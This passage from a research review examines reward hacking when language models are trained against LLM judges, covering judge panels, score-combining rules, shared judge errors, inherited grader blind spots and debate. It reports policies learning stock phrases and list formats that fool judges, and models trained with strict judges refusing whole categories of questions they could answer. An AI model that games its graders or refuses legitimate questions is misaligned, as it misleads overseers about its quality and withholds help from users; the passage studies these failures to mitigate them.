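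A panel of judges kept out of training can also grade the policy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, using a single judge to mark each answer against a checklist of criteria. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic check the criteria that this judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on the medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. On a separate health benchmark, the performance of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then declined, although its reward continued to rise.

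These shares are conservative, because one lenient panel member was enough to clear a criterion. The check also can't detect a fault in the checklist, because every judge follows it. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, even with the strong training judge, judges that compared answers without the checklist preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. Very different models can therefore make the same error when they judge by the same instructions.

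A policy can also fool a judge held out of training. *Checking the Checkers* describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that misled the held-out gold judge. These policies won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark.

### Three ways to turn several scores into a reward

Researchers usually call a panel of reward models an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three combining rules. For scores R_1 to R_k, they are

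mean: R_mean = (R_1 + … + R_k) / k

minimum: R_min = the lowest of R_1, …, R_k

variance-penalised: R_var = R_mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (R_i − R_mean)²

The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an output. The table applies these rules and the median to four invented outputs, with λ = 0.5.

| Output | True quality | Five judges' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
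| Ordinary answer | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One judge overrates it | 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| One judge underrates it | 7 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 1 | 5.8 | 7 | 1 | 2.9 |
| All judges overrate it | 5 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Taking the mean reduces the effect of one judge's mistake, but a large enough mistake can still decide which output scores highest, as in the second row. The minimum prevents this if at least one judge does not overrate the output, and the variance penalty prevents it if the judges disagree enough. Both rules also penalize the third output, the best of the four. On a safety panel, the judge that gave it a 1 might have wrongly flagged it as unsafe, and a policy trained on the minimum would learn to avoid whatever the strictest judge scores low. None of the rules protects against the fourth output, because every judge overrates it.

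The minimum and the median also require the judges' scores to have a common zero point. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between answers, so all its scores for a prompt can be shifted by any constant. When the judges' scores are averaged, the constant doesn't affect how answers compare, because it shifts every answer's mean equally. But if one model scores everything ten points lower than the others, its score is always the minimum, so the panel in effect has one judge. The variance penalty needs a common scale too. Variance is in squared units, so doubling every score quadruples the penalty but only doubles the mean, and a developer who rescales the scores has to choose λ again.

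### The first ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters on general instructions and used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. Each panel had five reward models built from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data. They differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the layer that outputs the score. In half the experiments, the researchers flipped 25 per cent of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

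The first experiments used best-of-K selection, with up to 12,500 candidate answers per prompt. The panels' final gold scores were up to about 30 per cent higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75 per cent higher with flipped labels. With flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell as the number of candidates grew if the panel's scores were combined by taking the mean, but not if they were combined using the minimum or the variance penalty.

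In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Preventing it also required a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the starting model:

reward − β · log(probability of the answer under the policy / its probability under the starting model).

With either of these two rules, a β of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which held the policy so close to the starting model that it improved much less. One reason for the difference is that, with flipped labels, training on the mean moved the policy towards outputs on which the judges disagreed. The variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold during that training, compared with only about 20 per cent under the variance penalty.

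This experiment favours panels in one respect, because the gold model both supplied all the labels and scored the results. Any bias that the reward models learned from it therefore counted as correct, and the experiment could measure only the errors that arose in learning from the labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and also varied how much the judges had in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

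The researchers then compared panels of five that shared their pretraining with panels of five that did not. For summaries of Reddit posts, they selected the best of up to 64 candidates and measured how often a larger reward model preferred the winner to an answer from the starting policy. With the largest reward models and the mean as the combining rule, the results were:

| Grader | Win rate |
|---|---|
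| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining, different fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Reinforcement learning gave the same ranking on summaries and on helpful dialogue. The larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single reward models and least often with panels whose members had different pretraining. Panels helped little on the third task, factually accurate summaries.

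The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the panels, so it may have made some of the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM-2, a general language model that had not seen this data. PaLM-2 ranked the graders similarly but revealed more reward hacking.

The choice of combining rule mattered less than the choice of judges. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found. Differences in the quality of the judges may explain this. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the labels could be wrong and the search covered far more candidates, so one model was more likely to give an erratic high score and the search was more likely to find it. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on the summaries.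 The minimum seems to help most when individual judges are unreliable and to make results worse when they are reliable.

### Errors that every reward model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies had changed that people had not asked for. They found five, and in each case every member of the panel favoured the change:

- The assistant wrote about half its answers as lists.
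- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied much longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also left out most numbers, which removes an easy way to be wrong.

The list habit would have been hard to predict from the training data, because lists made up about 8 per cent of both the answers that people preferred and those they rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a panel's scores reflect uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but poorly for answers far from the training data, where all the members can err in the same direction. Such an answer gets five similar high scores, so a variance penalty does not discourage it.

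*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models and averages their parameters into a single model, which avoids running a whole panel. The method relies on the observation that, when two models share the same pretraining, every point on a straight line between their fine-tuned parameters is also a working model. Models with different pretraining generally lack this property. *WARM* can therefore reduce the computation a panel needs only when its members share the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that kind of panel less effective.

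### Four judges from different developers

Models trained from different pretraining seeds are only mildly diverse, since they still share their architecture and data source. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested judges from different developers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to solve school mathematics problems without using an answer key. After each solution, they asked a judge "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability the judge assigned to "Yes" as the reward.

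When the policy served as its own judge, accuracy at first rose from about 30 per cent to more than 90 per cent, almost as fast as with an answer key. With further training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then used four judges: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the mean of their log-probabilities. This reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but the late collapse still happened. The policy learned to use stock phrases that most of the judges accepted, even when the solution was incorrect.

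A lenient combining rule is unlikely to be the main cause, because averaging logarithms penalises a single strong objection. Suppose that for one answer, three judges give "Yes" a probability of 90 per cent and the fourth gives it 1 per cent, while for another answer all four give it 60 per cent. The first answer has the higher ordinary mean (68 against 60 per cent), but the second has the higher mean logarithm (−0.51 against −1.23). To raise this reward, the policy had to avoid strong objections from any judge. But three of the judges were small models and one was the policy itself, so the experiment doesn't show how long a panel of stronger models would withstand this training.

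Giving the judge a few correct answers helped more than adding three judges. In separate runs with the policy as its own judge, Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the judge's prompt for some of the problems. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10 per cent of problems and declined only slightly at 1 per cent. They suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness.

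The form of the reward may also contribute. Suppose a stock phrase raises the log-probability of "Yes" by 0.05 on ordinary problems but lowers it by 10 when the judge can see that the answer is wrong. If the judge has the true answers to 1 per cent of problems, the phrase gains about 0.05 per problem on average and loses 0.10, so it lowers the average reward. This deters the model from using the phrase only if large differences in reward have large effects. Rentschler and Roberts subtract the group's mean from each reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it, as in the advantage formula in the first section, would weaken the deterrent.

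### Combining rules in a small best-of-K test

Afrin and Shihab also tested best-of-K selection on real answers. A small model produced 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. The researchers tried all 31 possible panels, from single judges to the full five, and several rules for combining the scores. They reserved 120 of the problems for the final comparison.

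Only about 3 per cent of the answers were correct, and 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct answer to find. Converting the published rates into counts gives:

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other data | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean of five | 12 |
| Minimum of five | 13 |
| Variance-penalised | 13 |
| Weighted by covariances | 13 |

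The rules that use all five judges differ by at most two problems, and none is statistically distinguishable from taking the mean. The five-judge panel's accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average single judge's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The panel also clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the winning answer's quality, so a panel can make scores less inflated without becoming much better at finding the right answer.

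This experiment searched through fixed candidates and didn't train a policy, so it tests the judges less severely than reinforcement learning does. The results come from one weak model on one task, so they can't establish that the combining rule never matters.

### Rewards that measure different things

All the rules so far assume that the judges are meant to measure the same quality. Developers also add up rewards for different qualities, and training on the sum can then teach the policy the wrong behaviour even if each reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a policy separate, equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Within five training steps, the policy had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, and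 the average sum had risen from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy had fallen from 25.8 to 9.0 per cent.

A group of eight invented answers shows how this happens. Six are wrong but meet the format and length requirements, so each scores 2. One is correct but too long and badly formatted, so it scores 1. The last meets none of the requirements and scores 0. The group's mean is 1.63 and its standard deviation 0.70, which gives the six wrong answers an advantage of +0.54 and the correct one −0.90. Training therefore makes the only correct answer less likely. As correct answers become rarer, fewer groups contain one, so the policy has less chance to learn from them.

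Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the weights during training. For each reward i, they calculate a priority

U_i = S_i · V_i · P_i,

and set its weight to the number of rewards times its share of all the priorities. S_i is large when the average of reward i is below the average of the others, V_i when it varies a lot and P_i when it has stopped improving. The formula for the first factor is

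S_i = log(1 + exp(k_s · (average of all rewards − average of reward i))).

If the accuracy reward averages 0.30 and the other two rewards average 0.95, then with k_s = 5 this factor alone gives accuracy a weight of 2.39 and each of the others a weight of 0.31. The correct but badly formatted answer now scores 2.39, and the tidy but wrong answers score 0.61.

In the main experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9 per cent before training, 37.5 per cent after training with equal weights and 60.7 per cent with adaptive weights. However, with adaptive weights, compliance with the format fell from 94 to 70 per cent and compliance with the length limit fell from 94 to 69 per cent. On open-ended chat, where a reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the average score rose only from 78.9 to 79.5. Those three rewards mostly rise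 and fall together, so the model is less likely to improve on one at the expense of another.

Safety training often combines rewards in this way, such as one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues leave safety to future work, and their method would need changes there. If the harmlessness reward averaged 0.98 and the helpfulness reward 0.50, the first factor would give harmlessness a weight of 0.30 and helpfulness 1.70. A helpful answer that causes harm would then score more than five times as much as a safe refusal. The harmlessness reward is supposed to prevent rare violations, so its weight should not fall because violations have become rare. Applied to several judges scoring the same quality, the method would also give the most weight to the judge with the lowest scores, even if that judge is raising false alarms.

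*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) corrects for correlations between rewards before adding them up. This achieved a higher total reward than normalising each reward separately, but the effective weight for length or structure was negative. In safety training, a developer would have to rule out negative weights, because they would reward outputs for failing a safety check.

### Safety rewards

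Very few published experiments train a policy on the combined verdicts of a full safety panel, and none of the work above does so. Agarwal and colleagues used one judge to reward the agents described in the first section. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains chatbots to resist harmful requests spread over several messages, uses five extra judges, but only to test the result. Its main version came first or second in all 25 combinations of judge and benchmark. *ShallowDefend* takes this as evidence of genuinely safer behaviour, but the argument is weaker the more the five judges share the training reward's errors.

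The experiment closest to a safety panel used two judges. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with Jev, the judge that returns only probabilities. On harmful prompts, the reward was one minus Jev's probability that the answer was harmful. In some runs, GPT-4o-mini judged the answer instead whenever Jev was less than 93 per cent confident in its verdict. On harmless prompts, the reward always discouraged refusals. The table gives the results for Llama, with two runs per reward.

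| Reward on harmful prompts | Harmful answers (HarmBench) | Refusals of harmless prompts (OR-Bench-Hard) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| Jev's probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% |
| Jev's verdict as yes or no | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% |
| Jev, with GPT-4o-mini for uncertain cases | 2.3%, 9.7% | 49.7%, 39.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini's verdict as yes or no | 6.0%, 7.7% | 29.7%, 31.5% |

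Adding the second judge did not clearly reduce harmful answers compared with using Jev's probability alone, but it clearly increased over-refusal. A human check of outputs from late in training found that, where Jev was uncertain, GPT-4o-mini flagged seven of the nine harmful answers but also 58 per cent of the harmless ones, which may explain these results. On Qwen, one of the two runs with both judges ended with 23.7 per cent harmful answers, almost the same as before training.

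The second judge could not correct Jev's confident mistakes because it was never given those answers. Consulting it every time would hardly have helped. In the human check, people labelled as harmful ten answers that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini flagged none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one, which was the same answer. The ten labels are doubtful, however, because the two annotators did not agree that any of these answers was harmful. Before training, Jev had confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers in a labelled dataset, and the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 confidently passed 15 of the same 30. If their errors were independent, Llama-Guard-3 would be expected to pass about 3 of them confidently.

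However, training did not always teach the model to exploit a mistake that the judges shared. In all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, the rate of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell, according to a separate safety classifier. In the main Llama run, it fell from 1.48 to 0.54 per cent of answers to harmful prompts. Other harmful answers usually fell faster, so the kind that Jev misses made up a growing share of those that remained. When Jev gave only yes-or-no rewards, the rate rose in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points.

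This difference matters for panels, because a majority vote also returns only yes or no. With Jev's yes-or-no verdicts, all eight answers had the same reward in 92 per cent of the groups for harmful prompts, so these groups gave no training signal. In the other groups, a single verdict produced a large update. With probabilities, 70 to 75 per cent of groups gave no signal, and the differences in reward were much smaller. The share of judges who approve an answer can take more values than a single yes-or-no verdict but fewer than a probability. Lee and colleagues did not test rewards with a few levels, so it is unknown whether vote shares would avoid the problem.

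### Comparison with the theory of shared errors

The reward-model experiments fit the prediction that averaging shrinks the judges' separate errors but not their shared ones. Panels whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and the habits that survived were those that every member favoured. Coste and colleagues found a clear gain from using four reward models instead of three but little from adding a fifth, as expected when correlation limits the effective number of votes. Rentschler and Roberts's experiment fits both parts of the prediction, since the reward became smoother but the collapse was unchanged.

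The theory is less useful for predicting when a policy will find an error that the judges share, because training changes the policy's outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about how to rank a policy's answers as the policy was trained further against one of them, especially when their pretraining differed. The judges can therefore look more independent across all outputs as training continues, even while they all favour the same list format or stock phrase. A developer who monitors only the average disagreement could mistake its rise for a good sign.

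## Training experiments on which grader errors a model inherits

A judge grades a model only during training, so the harm from a judge's mistake depends on whether it changes the model's behaviour on new questions. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured this in 814 training runs. Mistakes about single answers mostly affected only the questions they occurred on, but when a judge tended to reject answers to one kind of question, the effect spread to new questions of that kind.

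### Learning when to answer

Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions from memory or reply "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for an answer it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only when the grader accepts the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

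The graders included an answer key, five open-weight judges of about the same size as the trained models, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and artificial graders with mistakes inserted by hand. Each open-weight judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 50 per cent, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models hardly learned to abstain. On new questions about the best-known subjects in the PopQA dataset, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 after training with this judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

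The researchers therefore raised the judges' thresholds. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers. About 83 per cent of Llama's PopQA answers were right, so even a perfectly informed grader that accepted 35 per cent would have to reject at least 58 per cent of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83), though it could choose which ones.

### Mistakes about single answers

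One artificial grader accepted 35 per cent of wrong answers, with no pattern that a model could learn. After training, it accepted 83 to 85 per cent of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorised which wrong answers the grader accepted. On new questions it accepted 35 to 36 per cent, about the rate expected by chance. Real judges gave a similar result. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained with it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions only 3 points more often.

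*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found something similar in programming. Tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points compared with stricter tests, but *Checking the Checkers* notes that accuracy on new problems barely changed.

Correct verdicts about single answers did not carry over much to new questions either, where the graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Yue and Vance compared the trained models with the untrained model, which answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers agreed least. At the same rate of abstention, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than the untrained model on a 100-point scale, and models trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher.

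A grader's mistakes about the form of an answer do spread to new questions, because a model can use the same form on any question. In all eight runs, training with a grader that accepted long wrong answers made the model's answers to new questions longer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems and rewarded any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving early. When it was "python", the model learned to write code followed by an invented result, so accuracy fell almost to zero.

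A grader that wrongly rejects answers in one form does less harm if the model can use another form. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. The model can't avoid the error this way when a grader wrongly rejects answers to a certain kind of question, because it can't change the question. If training also rewards abstaining, the model can learn to abstain on all questions of that kind.

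### A category lost through twelve verdicts

The PopQA training set had 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 correctly, and the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. The judge often rated such answers as probably right, but its threshold for accepting an answer was about 98 per cent. For example, it gave "Rome" a 96 per cent chance of being correct for the Roman Republic.

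Yue and Vance then asked about 270 former states that did not appear in training. Before training, Llama gave the correct capital for 187 of them. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98 per cent of those 187, but for only 1 per cent of the present-day capitals it had previously got right. When they blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94 per cent of the cases it had refused, so training had not erased those answers.

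Strictness alone explains part of this loss. Models that abstained equally often after training with random rejections refused 50 per cent of the former-state capitals with Llama and 19 per cent with Qwen. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, the researchers copied a strict Mistral judge's rejections into a fixed grader and changed only its verdicts on those twelve answers:

| Correct former-state answers rejected in training | New former-state capitals refused by Llama | By Qwen |
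|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs. Refusals of questions about present-day capitals stayed between 1 and 6 per cent throughout. The researchers repeated the test with a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Rejecting all twelve answers instead of none raised Llama's refusals from 5 to 90 per cent. Because nothing else changed, these experiments show that the twelve verdicts caused most of the loss.

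The reward scheme helps to explain why four rejections had such a large effect on Llama. Llama had already answered five of the 17 questions wrongly, so with the four rejections only eight of its answers, fewer than half, earned a reward. Saying "I don't know" therefore earned a higher average reward across the category than answering did.

Training also turned differences in a judge's error rates into something close to a rule. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day states. The model trained with this judge refused 89 per cent of questions about former states and 5 per cent of those about present-day states.

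The same kind of loss occurred in a second category. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama models trained with strict judges refused to answer 83 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly and consistently. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42 per cent, and those trained with the answer key refused 3 per cent.

### A majority vote of five judges

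Yue and Vance also trained both models with a majority vote of all five open-weight judges, with thresholds set so that the panel accepted 35 per cent of answers. The panel rejected eleven of the twelve former-state answers from Qwen and ten of those from Llama. After training, Qwen refused 85 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known and Llama 95 per cent. When trained with single judges at the same strictness, Qwen had refused 53 to 82 per cent and Llama 89 to 98 per cent.

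The vote did not help because the judges rejected many of the same correct answers. Four of the judges were compared on PopQA, and of the correct answers each one rejected, 76 to 88 per cent were also rejected by at least two of the other three. An earlier section measured this kind of error overlap, but here it caused the trained models to lose most of a category.

The panel was nevertheless better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from Qwen, it would rank the right one higher 96 per cent of the time, compared with 90 to 94 per cent for single judges. A developer could therefore set a looser threshold for the panel. When the researchers loosened it until the panel accepted as many wrong answers as single judges did at a medium threshold, the panel rejected two of the twelve answers from Qwen and four from Llama, while single judges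 rejected four to eight. The researchers did not train a model with this looser panel. In the experiment with edited verdicts, four rejections were enough to remove most of the category for Llama, so the looser panel might reduce the damage without preventing it.

### Finding the loss before and after training

Overall figures do not show when a model has stopped answering one category of questions. Only 11 of the 750 questions in the regular PopQA test were about former-state capitals that Llama knew, so refusing all of them would lower its accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. In the lenient version of the twelve-verdict experiment, the models that stopped answering this category abstained slightly less often overall (6 per cent of questions, compared with 8).

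Models trained with strict judges did not withhold more correct answers in total than models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. Per 100 new questions, they refused 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for the random-rejection models. The strict judges mainly changed which kinds of question the models refused.

Yue and Vance recommend a check before training:

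1. Have the untrained model answer each training question many times, and keep the answers it gives with high agreement. A sample of answers that people have confirmed as right also works.
2. Run the judge on these answers at the threshold planned for training.
3. Group the questions by kind and calculate the share of answers rejected in each group.

If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the model will probably learn to refuse such questions. On PopQA, the strict judges rejected 75 per cent of high-agreement answers about former states, compared with 39 to 46 per cent of all high-agreement answers. After training, the developer should also break down refusals by kind of question.

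The check depends on choosing the right groups. The researchers put all capital questions in one group, and the judges rejected only 18 per cent of Llama's high-agreement correct answers in it, because most of the questions concerned familiar countries. This was the lowest share of any group, yet capital questions later showed the largest loss beyond that from random rejections. The check was also much less informative at the lenient threshold, where rejection counts hardly predicted which kinds of question the model would refuse most.

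### Using the model's own majority answer as the key

Since the graders' knowledge added so little, Yue and Vance tried a reward without labels or a judge. Before training, the model answered each training question 32 times. If at least 20 answers agreed, the shared answer became the answer key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

This method scored 0.2 points below the answer key on average across the two models and three question sets, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. It also preserved most of the vulnerable category, as Qwen refused to answer on 9 per cent of the former-state capitals it had known and Llama on 11 per cent. Training with Sonnet scored 2.0 points higher on average and preserved all these capitals, so a strong judge is still better if the developer can afford it.

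The method fails when a model often agrees with itself on wrong answers. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Qwen scored 3.4 points lower with this method than when trained with the answer key. When 20 to 25 of Qwen's 32 answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was right only 47 per cent of the time, so the reward encouraged Qwen to answer questions on which it should have abstained. Requiring 27 matching answers restored the lost performance, but a developer needs labelled questions to find such a threshold. Even with 100 labelled questions, estimates of the number of matching answers at which Qwen became right half the time ranged from 15 to 31.

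A very strict vote also causes losses. When all 32 answers had to agree, Qwen refused 24 per cent of the questions about former-state capitals and Llama refused 59 per cent.

### Recounting the vote during training

Yue and Vance counted the votes once, before training. Test-time reinforcement learning, introduced in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), takes a new vote as the model changes. At each step, the model answers a problem 64 times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent without using the correct answers in training.

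The method improved accuracy even though only 37 per cent of the labels were correct at first. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92 per cent of the rewards were correct, because even when the label was wrong, most wrong answers did not match it and so correctly received a reward of 0. For example, suppose that 11 of 64 answers agree on a wrong result, which becomes the label, while 5 are right and the other 48 are wrong in various other ways. The 48 correctly receive 0, so 75 per cent of the rewards are correct. But training encourages only the 11 wrong answers, so the accuracy of the rewards overstates the quality of the signal.

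*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation across whole batches of problems, testing whether the reward errors share a component or push the model in unrelated directions. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with voting. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards helped Llama models little or harmed them, but Zuo and colleagues' method raised Llama-3.1-8B from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500, so the vote seems to provide a useful signal.

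### Collapse towards a wrong consensus

Recounting the vote can also entrench a mistake. *Co-RL* (2026) analyses a problem with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability p. The average change in p during training is

dp/dt = η · p(1 − p) · G(p),

where η is the learning rate and G(p) has the same sign as p − ½. Above one half, training therefore pushes the model towards the right answer, and below one half towards the wrong one. If p is 0.4 and the model answers three times, exactly two answers are right 28.8 per cent of the time and exactly one is right 43.2 per cent. The update that favours the wrong answer is just as large as the one that favours the right answer, but it happens more often. Each such update makes the next vote more likely to be wrong.

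The advantage formula from the first section makes it harder for a model to escape a wrong majority answer. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that the penalty for disagreeing with the majority grows with the size of the majority. If a share v of the answers match the majority, their advantage is √((1 − v)/v), and the advantage of the others is −√(v/(1 − v)). When 31 of 32 answers agree, each of the 31 has an advantage of 0.18, and the remaining answer has an advantage of −5.6. Training then strongly discourages that answer even if it is correct.

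Average accuracy can hide this loss. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual mathematics problems through training with three models. Accuracy fell on 21.6 per cent of the problems, while only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8 per cent of problems even though average accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent, because the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve. Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of these problems reliably, lost accuracy on only 0.8 per cent of them.

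On problems that ended badly, the winning answer typically changed often at first and then settled on a wrong one. Lin and colleagues use how often the winning answer changes as a warning sign, which requires no labels. Their method reduces rewards while the winning answer is changing, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and often skips updates on a problem once a previously contested answer dominates. For Llama-3.2-3B, the method cut the share of problems that lost accuracy from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent.

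Methods that rely only on the model's own answers cannot detect a consensus that was wrong from the start, so more reliable repairs use outside evidence. In *JURY-RL*, a formal proof checker tests the majority answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this matched training with correct answers, with average scores of 35.4 and 35.6 in one comparison. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses external tools to check answers and adjust the vote. Safety judgements seldom allow such checks, so a developer would usually need human labels. In another study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

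### Open-ended and safety tasks

Yue and Vance's main results come from short factual answers and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Rejections also spread in three smaller models, but more weakly. Training included a KL penalty to keep each model close to its starting point. Without it, between 22 and 94 per cent of answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by about half in two Llama runs with a lenient judge. The finding that mistakes about single answers do not spread to other questions may therefore not hold when training changes the model more.

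A safety panel could cause a similar loss if it repeatedly flagged harmless answers on one topic and refusals received a higher reward. There is some evidence that refusals can spread between related prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models fine-tuned on harmful prompts paired with safe refusals went on to refuse more than 20 per cent of harmless prompts that looked harmful. The training examples were correct, though, so the experiment doesn't show that a judge's mistakes spread in the same way.

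*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a related case from Cheng and colleagues. Reinforcement learning meant to stop a model from agreeing too readily with users raised the share of true statements it called false from 38.5 to 51.5 per cent. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that many current reward models still have simple biases, but did not measure how much a policy trained on their scores would pick up those biases.

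Yue and Vance tried to extend their work to refusals. They had two untrained models respond to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the responses. No category's rejection rate for harmless answers was more than 10 percentage points above the median, so the researchers had no suitable blind spot to test and trained no models. Ten categories may have been too few to reveal one, since on the factual questions the rejections of answers about the capitals of former states were hard to see within the broader group of capital questions.

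## Training experiments that use debate to produce the reward

Debate tries to give one judge better evidence instead of adding more judges. One model answers a question, a second model attacks the answer, and the judge reads both before deciding whether the answer is right. The second model is rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer, unlike the judges in the earlier discussion experiments, who cooperated. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), for cases where the judge is too weak to check a whole answer but can check one disputed step. They argued that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an opponent is looking for flaws, so training models to win debates should reward correct answers.

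A hypothetical example shows how adding a critic differs from adding more judges. Suppose a judge who reads a long solution alone notices a fatal error 30 per cent of the time. A majority of three such judges, erring independently, would reject the solution only 21.6 per cent of the time. Now suppose a critic finds the error 80 per cent of the time, and the judge confirms a real error 90 per cent of the time once the critic points it out. A single judge then rejects the solution 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78 per cent of the time. But the critic also has a reason to attack correct solutions. If the judge believes 40 per cent of the critic's false objections, it rejects 40 per cent of the correct solutions that the critic attacks.

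### When a critic helps

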